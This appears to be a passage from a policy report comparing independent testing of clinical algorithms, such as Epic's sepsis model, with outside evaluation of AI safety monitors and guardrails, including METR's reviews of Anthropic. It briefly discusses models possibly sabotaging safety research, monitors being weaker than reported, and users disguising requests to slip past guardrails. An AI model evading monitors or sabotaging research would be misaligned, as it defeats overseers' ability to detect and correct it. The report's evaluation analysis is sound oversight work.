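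The internal version of the report also contained examples, which Anthropic had cut from the public version, of worrying behaviour by its models and how the monitoring had responded. After reading them, the reviewers thought that two routes by which a model could sabotage safety research were riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than the public evidence suggested. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld items and have people attack the monitoring system from end to end to look for weaknesses.

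Anthropic selected these examples for its own report, and they still lowered the reviewers' opinion of its monitoring, so its choice of examples is unlikely to explain the finding. But readers cannot work out from a set of examples what share of bad behaviour the monitors miss, and without the internal version they cannot judge whether "weaker" means slightly or much weaker.

### Vetoes, redactions and silent exits

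METR's reviews differed in what it could see and in what the companies could remove before publication.

| Review | What METR saw | What the company could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies' internal agents, May 2026 | Internal models, their written reasoning, and information on AI use and monitoring | Redact or anonymise its own information; leave without public notice | Removed some supporting details |
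| Anthropic's misalignment argument, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto the review; redact any part | Neither |
| AI's effect on research at Anthropic, November 2026 | The internal risk report and extensive other data | Redact any non-public information | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In the May exercise, a company could withdraw for any reason until it had approved the use of its information, and by then it would have seen METR's private report on it. Readers therefore cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left because it disliked the findings. Most of the companies invited to the London test of eye-disease software did not take part, but Rudnicka and colleagues could report how many, whereas the number of companies that withdrew from the May exercise can remain hidden.

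The companies had no right to approve the public report itself, and METR called this an improvement on earlier arrangements. They got a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. METR noted redactions in the report only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions.

In October, Anthropic could have stopped the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that the company made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions during its checks. They called the review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal risk report, so they relied on Anthropic's descriptions of its monitors.

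The November assessment went much deeper, but outsiders can check less of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, so it is not evidence about monitors, but it shows how redaction can affect a review with extensive access. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed details were confidential and could help rival developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

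Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how a company speeds up its research would be useful to competitors. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers most need to see evidence when it is ambiguous. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers who want to know how uncertain that assessment was have to rely mostly on METR's judgement.

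### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic has since offered METR closer access. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. On 15 October the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun doing this with METR. It said that because some safety information could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, it would show that information to evaluators and let them publish evidence and conclusions.

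春夏冬 reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require redactions only in categories set in advance, though it has the final say on what falls into a category. The team may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. In the November assessment, Anthropic could redact anything non-public, so that work probably ran under a separate agreement.

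The team does not automatically see customer data, legally privileged material or details of how the models are built. Without customer data, it would struggle to measure how well Anthropic's guardrails work on customers' conversations. The lack of model design details could matter too, because METR relied on such details in May to judge that written reasoning could give monitors a lot of information. Anthropic says model design is rarely relevant to risk and that evaluators who also work with its competitors might accidentally leak it. Anthropic can approve exceptions.

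Other evaluators have fewer rights. At the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, the company decides what an evaluator sees and must approve what the evaluator publishes. At the middle level, evaluators can publish without approval but see less than METR's team. Anthropic hopes eventually to have several evaluators at the top level, each publishing its own analysis.

### Whether METR is independent enough

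Critics doubted METR's role before Anthropic announced these terms. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, is too small, and has no authority that Anthropic could not take away.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

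The first part of the financial argument is that METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. The second is that METR has links to Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, supported the organisation from which METR split off. The funder's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR later received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that the funder expected the money to reach METR, but acknowledges having no proof.

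The $10 million matters less now than it may have before, because METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. How far this answers the criticism depends on who gave the money and how much METR still relies on free access to models.

Anthropic's test of independence is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR could pay its staff without Anthropic, but it has trouble meeting the operational condition because it could not review Anthropic's internal monitors without the company's permission. METR acknowledged in its May report that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this had affected the design of the exercise and how readily it objected to redactions. In some cases, it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible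 nor particularly relevant. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, though a hospital choosing between vendors would want such comparisons.

These pressures have not stopped METR from criticising Anthropic. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covered the company's February report, stated, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." The October review was also harsh. If close ties have biased METR's work, the bias is more likely to affect what it leaves out than its published verdicts, and outsiders cannot check for omissions.

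Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. But Anthropic let METR in voluntarily and could presumably end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. METR is also much smaller, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands.

Anthropic accepts that funding is a problem. According to 春夏冬, it thinks governments or a fund with several contributors should eventually pay for outside evaluation. Neither source of funding exists yet, so Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for similar work, and is discussing trials in which non-profits such as METR would cover their own costs.

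### A review of an argument and a test of a monitor

Epic objected to the 2021 sepsis study, but the company had not chosen the patients, and readers could calculate from the paper how many true cases the model had missed. In its October review, METR gives an informed opinion on whether Anthropic's argument is sound, but the review includes no comparable count for any monitor, and METR did not choose the cases it read about.

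Epic's claim could also be proved wrong because it gave a definite range for the AUROC, whereas Anthropic gave no such range when it claimed that safeguards would "likely" mitigate a catastrophe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are generally too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. METR's judgement that monitoring was weaker than it looked in public fits the prediction that vendor figures will exceed independent ones, but it does not test that prediction because neither side gave a figure.

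Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Readers could then form their own view and judge the evaluator's work. This would also somewhat ease the dispute over METR's independence, since a biased reading is easier to spot when the evidence is public. The November redactions show how far a company's commercial interests can limit what is published, however willing the evaluator is to share it.

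Outside reviewers need more than access to measure how well a monitor works. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made a similar point about METR's new role, saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Attacking a monitor can show that it fails, but not how often it would fail in normal use, because attackers look for its weak points.

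A team with employee-like access could get closer to what the hospital researchers did. It could write its own harmful agent transcripts, mix them into ordinary work without telling the staff who run the monitor, and count the alarms at the threshold already in use. If the monitor caught 90 of 100, its true sensitivity on such cases would probably be between 83% and 94%. The team could also estimate the false-positive rate from the ordinary transcripts if someone checked the flagged ones for real misbehaviour. The planted cases might still be more obvious than a capable model's own misbehaviour, but Anthropic would not have chosen them. METR could publish both rates without revealing how the monitor works.

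## Rules for clinical algorithms and surveys of hospital practice

When Epic released its sepsis model, no US rule required the company to publish a test of its accuracy or required hospitals to test the model before turning it on. Since then, federal agencies, a state attorney general and a coalition of hospitals and companies have tried to make vendors or buyers more careful. Few of these measures have produced evidence that they changed anyone's behavior.

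### How the sepsis model spread

Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that 170 hospitals and care providers had adopted the model by the time the University of Michigan researchers published their results in 2021. The model did not need FDA review. Nobody tracked its safety or performance across hospitals, and doctors had no central body to tell when they thought it had missed a patient.

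Epic told Pew Charitable Trusts that more than 2,300 hospitals and 48,000 clinics could see its models and the supporting documents, and that the Michigan team had overlooked two published studies of the model's performance. Access to documents is useful, but it doesn't replace testing the model. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. Many buyers already ran Epic's record software, so turning on its sepsis model was probably easier than buying a rival's. Seeing other hospitals adopt the model may also have reassured them.

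Bad results did not quickly stop hospitals from using the model. All four health systems in the 2026 study of version 2 used version 1 for live alerts until they switched. One of them, the University of Michigan, switched in November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers found that version 1 missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. This was not necessarily careless, because a hospital may prefer a weak alert to none while it waits for something better. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using version 2, which Epic had released after the outside criticism. The first multicentre test of version 2 appeared six months later.

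### Which software the FDA reviews

The FDA regulates medical devices, and software can count as one. In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which exempts some software that helps clinicians make decisions. To be exempt, the software has to meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
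- It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

Software that reads photographs of the retina fails the first condition and needs FDA authorisation. It is less clear whether a formula that combines items from a patient's record needs it too. Epic could point out that a hospital's administrators can see the formula for version 1, but a nurse who sees only a score of 6 can hardly review the reasons for it during a shift.

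The FDA published draft guidance on the exemption in 2017 and 2019 but did not finalize it until September 2022. Version 1 of the sepsis model spread during those years. The final guidance treats software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts staff as a device. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed the guidance, mainly for software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. The agency remained concerned about urgent decisions, which leave clinicians little time to check the software's reasoning.

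Some companies do seek authorisation. In April 2024 the FDA authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, which estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from laboratory results and other data. This is some evidence that the agency's position influences developers, although a small company may also want authorisation as a selling point. There is no comparable sign that the 2022 guidance, which is not binding, slowed the use of Epic's model. Hundreds of hospitals adopted version 2 after the guidance came out.

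FDA review also leaves buyers short of information, because the agency's public summaries often omit even the study design. Once a product is on sale, the FDA can order its manufacturer to collect more data, but Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* reports that the agency considers this power limited and lacks the resources to use it much more. The FDA has asked for public comment on how to measure performance in real use and detect drift, but that work was still preliminary in August 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026).

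### The disclosure rule and its repeal

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic record systems, which lets it set conditions for software that the FDA does not review. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. In a 2021 survey, 96% of hospitals had a certified system, according to the Federal Register (2025). A vendor that ignored ONC's conditions would therefore lose most of its market.

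ONC used this influence in its HTI-1 rule, finalised in December 2023. For each predictive tool supplied with certified software, the vendor had to give users 31 facts, which ONC called source attributes and others called a model card. These included who developed and funded the tool, its intended use, the data behind it, how it was validated, how well it performed and how the vendor would maintain it. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), vendors had to provide this information by the end of 2024, in plain language and within the record system or through a link from it. They also had to identify and reduce their tools' risks. ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains that the duty covered other companies' tools if the vendor supplied them as part of its certified product.

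ONC did not check whether the tools were accurate. ONC's *Decision Support Interventions (DSI) and Predictive Models* (2023), a set of slides on the proposal, explains that certification applied to the record software and not to the prediction tool. HTI-1 did not require independent validation either, and a vendor with no results from outside data could state that the information was unavailable.

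If HTI-1 had existed in 2018, a hospital could have learned that Epic's sepsis model used antibiotic orders as an input and whether anyone had tested it outside the hospitals that supplied its training data. That might have led a careful buyer to test the model. But the hospital could not have learned that the model's AUROC was 0.63 at Michigan, because the team there had not yet measured it.

ONC has now repealed the disclosure duty. In December 2025 it proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and cut back seven others, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removed only 14 criteria, but Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that it removed the model cards and the risk-management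 duty entirely. The repeal takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, so the disclosure duty will have lasted just under two years.

Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises ONC's three reasons for this part of the proposal: clinicians rarely opened the model cards while caring for patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for a federal rule against discrimination. Most people who commented on this part opposed it. Some commenters, and The Regulatory Review, argued that the cards were written for the staff who choose and oversee a hospital's software. The California Attorney General (2026) wrote to ONC that the cards could reveal whether a tool was likely to give biased or incorrect results, for example by showing which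 patients its training data represented.

ONC's point about clinicians is believable, since a nurse answering an alert has no time to read about training data. It does not address whether hospital committees used the model cards. Evidence that hospitals with the cards rejected tools, negotiated different terms or ran more tests would have been a strong argument for keeping the rule, but nobody appears to have collected any. ONC estimates savings of $1.55 billion, the present value of about $108 million a year continuing indefinitely, but that figure covers every change in HTI-5, so it does not show what the model cards cost.

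The two protections ONC cited leave a large gap. Many predictive tools in record systems fall outside FDA review. The discrimination rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by the tools they use, so a hospital could comply while using a tool that is equally inaccurate for everyone. The duty also falls on the hospital, which may no longer be able to get the information it needs from the vendor. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 facts from vendors in purchase contracts and again at every update. A large health system could probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital has much less bargaining power.

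### Contract terms that stop users from speaking

Independent validation depends on hospitals being free to publish what they find, and software contracts used to threaten that freedom. A 2015 *Politico* investigation found that several large medical record vendors had contracts with clauses that could stop hospitals from discussing faults in the software.

The Cures Act banned most such terms for vendors of certified record software, and ONC's rule implementing the ban took effect in 2020. These vendors may not restrict what users communicate about the software's usability and security or about their experience with it. The protection is strongest for reports of safety hazards to government agencies, accreditation bodies and patient safety organisations. Vendors also had to tell customers that they would not enforce older contract terms that broke the rule.

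The rule's exceptions let a vendor restrict discussion of parts of the software that users never see, which could include an algorithm's internal workings. A vendor may also protect its intellectual property, within limits, and restrict what customers disclose about products still in development or testing. A hospital should be free to publish how many patients with sepsis an alert missed, but perhaps not the formula behind the alert or the results of a trial version.

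HTI-5 seems to have left this protection unchanged. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) discusses changes to five sets of conditions that certified vendors must meet, but not to the conditions on communications.

The Michigan sepsis study came out about a year after the ban took effect, but the timing does not show that the ban made it possible. Other researchers had already published the model's accuracy at five hospitals in 2019. The ban may matter more for hospitals without university researchers or lawyers, which would be the first to back down if a vendor objected. No one has a good count of the results that contracts suppressed before 2020, or of those that hospitals have published since because the ban protects them. The ban also does not cover companies that sell other medical software. The makers of the seven eye-screening algorithms in the US head-to-head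 test, for example, could still ask for anonymity as a condition of taking part.

### What hospitals test

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a 2023 American Hospital Association survey to estimate how many hospitals check their tools.

| | Share |
|---|---|
| Hospitals that used predictive models | 65% |
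| Of those, used models from their record-system vendor | 79% |
| Of those, tested models for accuracy on local data | 61% |
| Of those, tested models for bias on local data | 44% |

The last three rows are shares of the hospitals that used predictive models. About one in four of all US hospitals therefore used such models without reporting a local test of their accuracy (0.65 × 0.39 ≈ 0.25).

Hospitals were more likely to run local tests if they had developed some of their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system. An independent hospital with low margins that buys all its models is therefore the least likely to test them, although it depends most on the vendor's figures. Such a hospital may differ most from the large centres where vendors and researchers usually measure accuracy.

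A later federal report, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023–2024* (2025), gives higher numbers. In 2024 about seven in ten hospitals used predictive AI, close to Richwine and colleagues' figure for 2025. Roughly four in five of those had evaluated it for accuracy, and about three-quarters for bias. The increase is encouraging, but part of it may come from how the two reports counted hospitals that had tested only some of their models. It also came before vendors had to supply model cards, so the cards cannot have caused it unless hospitals were preparing for them.

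These surveys rely on what hospitals report about themselves, so a hospital that looked at 50 alerts and one that analysed 30,000 patient stays could both say they had tested for accuracy. The published figures don't show how often a test led a hospital to change a threshold or turn a model off. If hospitals almost never act on poor results, more testing would do little for patients.

In 2024 Epic released free software that helps hospitals measure how well Epic's models perform on their own patients. This makes testing somewhat easier for hospitals that lack data scientists, but Epic influences which measures they see and how the software calculates them. The choice of calculation can change the AUROC considerably.

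### The Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies

False accuracy claims can also break consumer law, which applies whether or not the FDA reviews the product. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software uses generative AI to summarise patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data in real time.

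Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, where a hallucination is a false statement that an AI system presents as fact. The attorney general's office concluded that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty.

Even if reviewers found no severe errors, they would have to check about 300,000 independent summaries to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000 (ln 0.05 / ln 0.99999 ≈ 300,000). The company's claimed rate depends on what it counts as a severe hallucination. A summary that leaves out an allergy could do more harm than one that invents a minor symptom, but the omission might not count as a hallucination.

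The settlement lasts five years. If Pieces advertises an accuracy figure, it must either explain what the figure means and how it calculated it, or hire an independent auditor to support the claim. It must also tell customers about known ways its products could cause harm. These terms give buyers more information than the federal order against Workado, which allows the company to keep the supporting evidence in its files.

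The settlement gives Pieces a legal reason to change its marketing, so it is the clearest case here of a measure aimed at a particular vendor figure. Its wider effect is unknown. No court ruled on the claim, the terms do not bind other companies, and no one has published a comparison of vendors' advertising before and after the settlement. Such a settlement also requires an attorney general to notice a doubtful claim. "Less than one in 100,000" attracts attention, but the AUROC that Epic gave for its no-show model looked ordinary.

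Large buyers can sometimes do this work themselves. Nonalgorithmic describes records from a Medicare pilot in six states, in which AI vendors help decide whether Medicare will pay for a treatment. In the first three months, Medicare's administrators sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the share to 84%, so reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. Some of those requests may have gone to a human by design, so they may not all be AI errors. The public learned of the records only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for them.

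### Shared testing and the Coalition for Health AI

If every hospital tests every tool, thousands of them repeat the same work, and those with the least money do it badly or not at all. A group of academic medical centres and technology companies founded the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) in 2021 to develop common standards. Shah, Halamka and colleagues (2023) proposed in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* that shared laboratories test products on data from many places and publish the results. The authors included leaders of CHAI and officials from the FDA and ONC.

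Critics objected to who would run the laboratories. CHAI's members include some of the largest technology companies and several medical centres that develop or invest in AI products. In 2024 Republican members of Congress warned that big organisations could judge their smaller competitors and set standards that only big organisations could afford to meet. The following year the deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, told *Politico* that the department did not support CHAI.

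A shared laboratory also has a scientific limit, because performance varies so much between hospitals that the laboratory's average would not predict performance at any one of them. The laboratory would still identify a product that did badly everywhere. Comparisons that name each product, like the London test of eye-screening software, would help buyers more than a pass mark, because products that all pass can have very different false-alarm rates.

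So far CHAI has been more visible for its templates than for test results. Its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for sepsis tools reflects several lessons from research on Epic's model. It recommends measuring PPV at a sensitivity of 90% and checking how long before antibiotic treatment an alert arrives. It also suggests repeating the analysis without patients who are already on antibiotics, and cites the 2021 Michigan study on this point.

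The framework is much weaker on monitoring after the first test. Its template has a space next to each measure for how often to monitor it, whether the developer or the hospital should do so, and when one should notify the other. These spaces are all empty for sensitivity, PPV and AUROC. The template also offers more than one definition of sepsis without choosing between them, so two hospitals could follow it and get results that aren't comparable.

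In 2025 CHAI and the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published voluntary guidance that encourages hospitals to validate AI tools locally and keep monitoring them. Accreditation could make the guidance far more effective, because hospitals work hard to stay accredited, but there is no evidence yet that the guidance has increased testing.

### Cost, delay and trade secrets

Vendors argue that rules like HTI-1 cost more than they are worth. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the companies that make record systems, welcomed several parts of HTI-5 and said they would benefit developers and clinicians. Compliance is also harder for a small company than for Epic, which can spread the cost over thousands of hospitals. A heavy disclosure rule could therefore strengthen the largest vendor, whose models were one of the reasons for wanting disclosure. But without disclosure,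 each hospital has to pay to investigate training data that the vendor could describe once for all of them.

Delaying the release of a tool that works can harm patients. In the small MetroHealth trial, patients whose doctors received alerts from version 1 of the sepsis model got antibiotics sooner, and a long review before release would have postponed that benefit. Releasing an untested tool can also harm patients if it produces thousands of false alarms. A silent trial at a few hospitals would take months instead of years, and the vendor could keep improving the tool in the meantime.

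The trade-secret argument is strongest for training data and model design, which could help a competitor build the same product, and weak for accuracy results. The Michigan team needed only the scores and the patients' records to measure sensitivity and positive predictive value, and publishing those figures did not show rivals how to copy the model. Epic has also undermined the argument by letting customers' administrators see the full formula.

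Paragon Health Institute, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, proposes a cheaper system for AI devices whose output can change unpredictably. Manufacturers would periodically rerun the test they used for FDA review, less often if the results stayed stable. Hospitals would pool anonymous performance data in a registry. Manufacturers and hospitals would not share code or patients' records with each other.

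Rerunning the original test would catch changes introduced by a product update but miss problems caused by a change in patients, because the test cases would stay the same. Version 1 of the sepsis model, a fixed formula, would have scored the same on every rerun even as its alerts rose sharply at the start of the pandemic. The registry could have caught that problem if hospitals had reported their false alarms and missed cases as well as their alerts. Paragon would make participation voluntary and expects fear of lawsuits to persuade manufacturers to join, but a manufacturer that suspects its product is weak has an equally good legal reason to stay out.

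## Disclosure and validation rules for AI monitors

US hospitals briefly had a disclosure rule, but it did not require anyone to test a tool independently, and ONC has now repealed it. The rules that cover AI monitors apply mainly to the few companies that build the most advanced models. A bank that buys a guardrail for its chatbot gets little help from them, so for now it has to ask the vendor for evidence or collect its own.

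### What current rules require

| | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary way to meet legal duties | Law | Law from 1 January 2027 | Declaration |
| Outside tests of safeguards | Required, with two exceptions | Developer describes its approach | No audit requirement | "Where appropriate" |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | None |
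| What the public sees | Summaries, with removals | Safety framework and risk summaries, with redactions | Safety plans and transparency reports, with redactions | Non-sensitive findings in a standard format |

The EU AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm, and the Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. The European Commission describes the code's safety chapter as relevant only to a small number of providers, and the experts who led the drafting assumed 5 to 15. Enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

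The chapter, which appears online as Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs as an example of a suitable safeguard. A company must test whether any safeguard it relies on works as planned, whether anyone has bypassed it and how likely its effectiveness is to change. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as an earlier one or the company searched for qualified evaluators and found none. These are the most demanding of the four sets of rules, but they set no minimum sensitivity and do not require companies to report a false-positive rate.

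California's law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its fullest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law's text, these large developers must publish a framework that describes how they use third parties to assess their safeguards. They must also explain how they manage the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management, except reasonable ones made in good faith. An invented accuracy figure for a guardrail against bioweapons could well violate that ban.

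*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law requires no outside verification and sets no minimum standard, so a company could state that it does almost nothing about a risk and still comply. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Both points have some merit, but transparency helps only if companies publish something a reader can check. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies, found that even the fuller frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

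New York's law closely follows California's after amendments that the governor signed in March 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Earlier drafts required third-party audits, but the final version does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The state seems to be preparing to enforce the law. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit in November.

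The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 comes closest to setting a common format for results. Its signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard form and to create a shared public repository, which could include stress-test results. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies, and reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. Microsoft signed, but Amazon, which also sells guardrails, is on neither list.

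### Five ways to get better evidence

| Option | Clinical failure it could have caught | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard disclosure sheet | Epic's use of billing codes to define sepsis | A tool that does worse for the buyer than in the vendor's test |
| Right to test and publish | The eye-screening product that missed 26% of the most advanced cases and is still on nobody's public list | Products that nobody chooses to test |
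| Local validation with a silent trial | Sepsis alerts at Michigan, of which only 12% were correct | Rare harms and determined attackers |
| Independent test on hidden cases | Epic's no-show model, which fell well short in both outside studies | Differences between buyers |
| Incident reports, and retests after updates | The jump in sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived | Harms that nobody notices |

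Of the five, the disclosure sheet takes the least effort, and having it makes the other four easier to run. A silent trial is the most useful step for a buyer worried about false alarms. Neither the sheet nor the trial would do much against an attacker who studies the monitor.

### The disclosure sheet

A useful sheet could fit on one page. This one is for an invented guardrail:

| Item | Example entry |
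|---|---|
| Target definition | Requests for help with fraud or hacking, under the vendor's published policy; two people labelled each prompt and a third settled disagreements |
| Test data | 3,000 harmless prompts drawn at random from two banks' chatbots, and 138 harmful prompts written by an outside firm; the vendor trained on none of them |
| Prevalence | 4.4% in the test; an estimated 0.01% in the banks' traffic |
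| Threshold | 0.8, the default, applied to each prompt separately |
| Sensitivity | 124 of 138, or 90% (95% interval: 84% to 94%) |
| False-positive rate | 3 of 3,000, or 0.1% (95% interval: 0.02% to 0.3%) |
| Exclusions | 9 harmful and 120 harmless prompts that were too long for the guardrail |
| Version and date | Version 3.2, October 2026 |

A bank with similar traffic could calculate from this that about 8% of alarms would be correct. It could also see that the true share might be anywhere from 3% to 30%, based on the interval for the false-positive rate alone. Counting the nine long harmful prompts as missed would lower sensitivity from 90% to 84%.

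The FTC's *Decision and Order* against Workado already requires the company to keep much of this information, including the proportions of each class of text in its test data and any test or customer complaint that contradicts its claims. A disclosure sheet would also give buyers the main facts.

A vendor that has tested its product properly already has every number on the sheet. Any other vendor would need to label about 3,100 prompts. If two people each spent a minute on every prompt, the labeling would take roughly 105 hours in total, which is manageable even for a small company.

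The vendor is also best placed to game the sheet, because it could run ten tests and publish only the best result. If the monitor's true sensitivity were 90% and each test used 138 harmful prompts, the best of ten results would typically be near 94% by luck. The rule should require vendors to list every test they ran on that version. The FTC's demand for contradictory evidence does this in part. Vendors could still choose easy prompts, and even honestly reported results may not reflect how the monitor performs for a particular customer.

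### How many cases a test needs

The calculation used to find how many harmless cases are needed to set a threshold also applies to checking a false-positive rate. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 harmless cases with no false alarms (ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000). One false alarm raises the requirement to about 4,700 cases, and three raise it to about 7,800. The invented guardrail had three false alarms in 3,000 cases, so its results cannot support a claim of "below 0.1%".

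These cases take less work than they seem to. When harm is rare, nearly every message in a random sample of live traffic is harmless, so staff need to read only the messages the monitor flags.

Sensitivity needs fewer cases, but someone has to find or write them. For an expected sensitivity s and a margin of error d, the usual formula is:

n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) / d²

If a monitor's sensitivity is 90%, a tester needs about 138 harmful messages to estimate it within 5 percentage points, and about 864 to estimate it within 2 points. If 100 in every million messages are harmful, the tester would have to read about 1.4 million random messages to find 138 harmful ones.

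The 138 cases are also enough for only one overall sensitivity figure. If a vendor spreads them over ten kinds of harm, there are about 14 cases of each. A monitor that caught all 14 cases of one kind could still have a true sensitivity of only 81% for that kind. A buyer who wants a separate figure for each kind needs 138 cases of each.

Both calculations assume that future cases will come from the same population as the test cases. If they don't, testing more cases from the original population won't correct the error. Suppose users find a new way to disguise requests, the monitor catches none of the requests disguised this way, and these grow to a fifth of all harmful requests. Sensitivity would then fall from the measured 90% to 72%, even if the original test had included a million cases. Similarly, testing a monitor on three thousand harmless questions from bank customers doesn't measure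 how often it raises false alarms on computer code.

### The right to test and publish

A right to publish test results places almost no burden on the vendor and lets all customers benefit from one customer's testing. But the buyers who most need the results would probably produce few of them, because testing takes staff and data that large customers are more likely to have.

Contracts can remove this right. Some database companies have long barred customers from publishing benchmark results without permission. These terms are called DeWitt clauses, after a computer scientist whose tests Oracle objected to in the 1980s. A guardrail buyer should check the contract for a similar ban or a requirement to get the vendor's approval before publishing. General rules against sending harmful content can also be a problem, because testing a guardrail requires sending a lot of it. Hartmann et al. and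 Kang et al. both published results for named Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI services, so contract terms have not stopped academic tests of the largest vendors.

Companies that sign the EU code promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find, provided the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not misusing personal data. A company can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. But each company sets its own criteria for choosing these evaluators, and the promise applies to the most advanced models, so a bank that tested a separately sold guardrail would not have this protection. Congress gave hospitals a broader right when it banned most gag clauses in contracts for certified health record software, and it could do the same for AI monitors.

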